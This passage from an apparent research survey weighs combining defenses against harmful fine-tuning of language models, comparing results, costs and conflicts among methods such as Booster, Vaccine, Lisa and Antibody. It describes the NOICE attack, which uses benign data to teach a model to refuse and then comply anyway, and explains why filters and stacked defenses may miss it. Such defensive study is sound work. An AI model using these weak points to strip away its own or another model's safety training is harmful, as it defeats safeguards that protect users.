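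In 2026, Akram and colleagues built a similar hybrid called VaccineBooster. Each training step computes Booster's correction from a harmful batch, restores the original parameters, and computes a safety gradient with Vaccine's disturbance applied. It then adds the correction to the gradient and updates the model once. Each step takes about four passes through the model, compared with one for ordinary safety training.

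In the earlier comparison, which used an attack with 500 purely harmful examples, the hybrid had the lowest moderation score, 0.315, against 0.401 for Booster and 0.411 for Vaccine. But it refused only 20% of harmful requests, while Vaccine refused 30% and Booster 50%. The researchers suggest that disturbing the representations makes the content safer, while Booster's correction preserves explicit refusals.

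The evidence for this trade-off is very weak. The study used only ten prompts, and the same hybrid refused 20% of requests in one run and 40% in another. The study also had no undefended model for comparison. Its default λ for Booster's correction was only 0.001, compared with 5 in the original Booster experiments. Huang and colleagues found that Booster was already much weaker at λ = 0.1, with a harmful score of 25.6% instead of 8.3%. At 0.001 the correction may have done almost nothing, in which case the hybrid was mostly Vaccine and the "Booster" model had received mostly ordinary safety training.

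Combining methods at this stage may be more promising as a way to save time. Ordinary safety training was 2.46 times as fast with the safety examples selected by *Pharmacist* (2025) as with the full set, which could offset much of the time added by Booster's three passes per training step. But faster training isn't evidence that using the defenses together would add protection.

### Reasons for and against layering defenses

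The main argument for combining stages is that they fail for different reasons. Filters miss disguised examples, immunization loses its effect during long training, and many repair methods work poorly after severe damage. Even an imperfect filter makes the later stages easier, and repair can deal with damage from benign data.

However, defenses at different stages can share a weakness. Suppose half of an attacker's success comes from ordinary harmful examples and half from disguised ones. If two defenses each stop all the ordinary examples and none of the disguised ones, either one alone halves the harmful score. By the formula, using both should cut the score to a quarter, but it stays at half.

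This is a concern because the tests of Booster with Lisa all used BeaverTails for the provider's harmful data, the attacker's examples and the judge. Nguyen and colleagues checked Antibody's weights on harmful examples from another source, and they remained low. But they reported only the weights, not how safe the fine-tuned model was.

An attack called NOICE uses only harmless requests. It trains the model to begin by refusing on safety grounds and then to answer anyway, a habit that carries over to harmful requests. A content filter would find nothing harmful to remove, and a defense that simulates training on harmful examples might not protect against it. Combining the two defenses would add little protection if neither worked against the attack.

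Some defenses that work well alone may even work against each other. Booster flattens the harmful loss, while Panacea needs it to be steep. Booster models also start fine-tuning with a lower harmful loss, which could make harmful examples harder to identify with the Bayesian Data Scheduler, because it detects them by their unusually high losses.

Losses of task accuracy can also add up when defenses are combined, but they don't always, so they need to be measured. In the Booster experiments on math, Booster alone raised Llama's average accuracy from 15.6% to 18.1%, while Lisa alone lowered it to 12.0%. Together they reached 13.8%, so adding Lisa removed more accuracy than Booster had gained. On newer models, the same pair raised accuracy from 59.5% without a defense to 61.1% on Gemma, and from 66.8% to 69.1% on Qwen.

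The extra computing time and memory depend on which stages the provider combines. Antibody increased the one-time safety training from 1.00 to 5.81 hours. It also lengthened each fine-tuning job by 12 minutes, from 0.26 to 0.46 hours. Over 1,000 jobs, that adds 200 hours, far more than the extra safety training. In the same test, Lisa added no measurable time to a job but raised the memory needed from 40 to 54 gigabytes.

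The better the first defense works, the less a second one helps, but these drawbacks stay the same. Adding Lisa to Booster lowered the harmful score by only 1.2 points for Qwen on the math task, but by 24 points for Gemma on film reviews.
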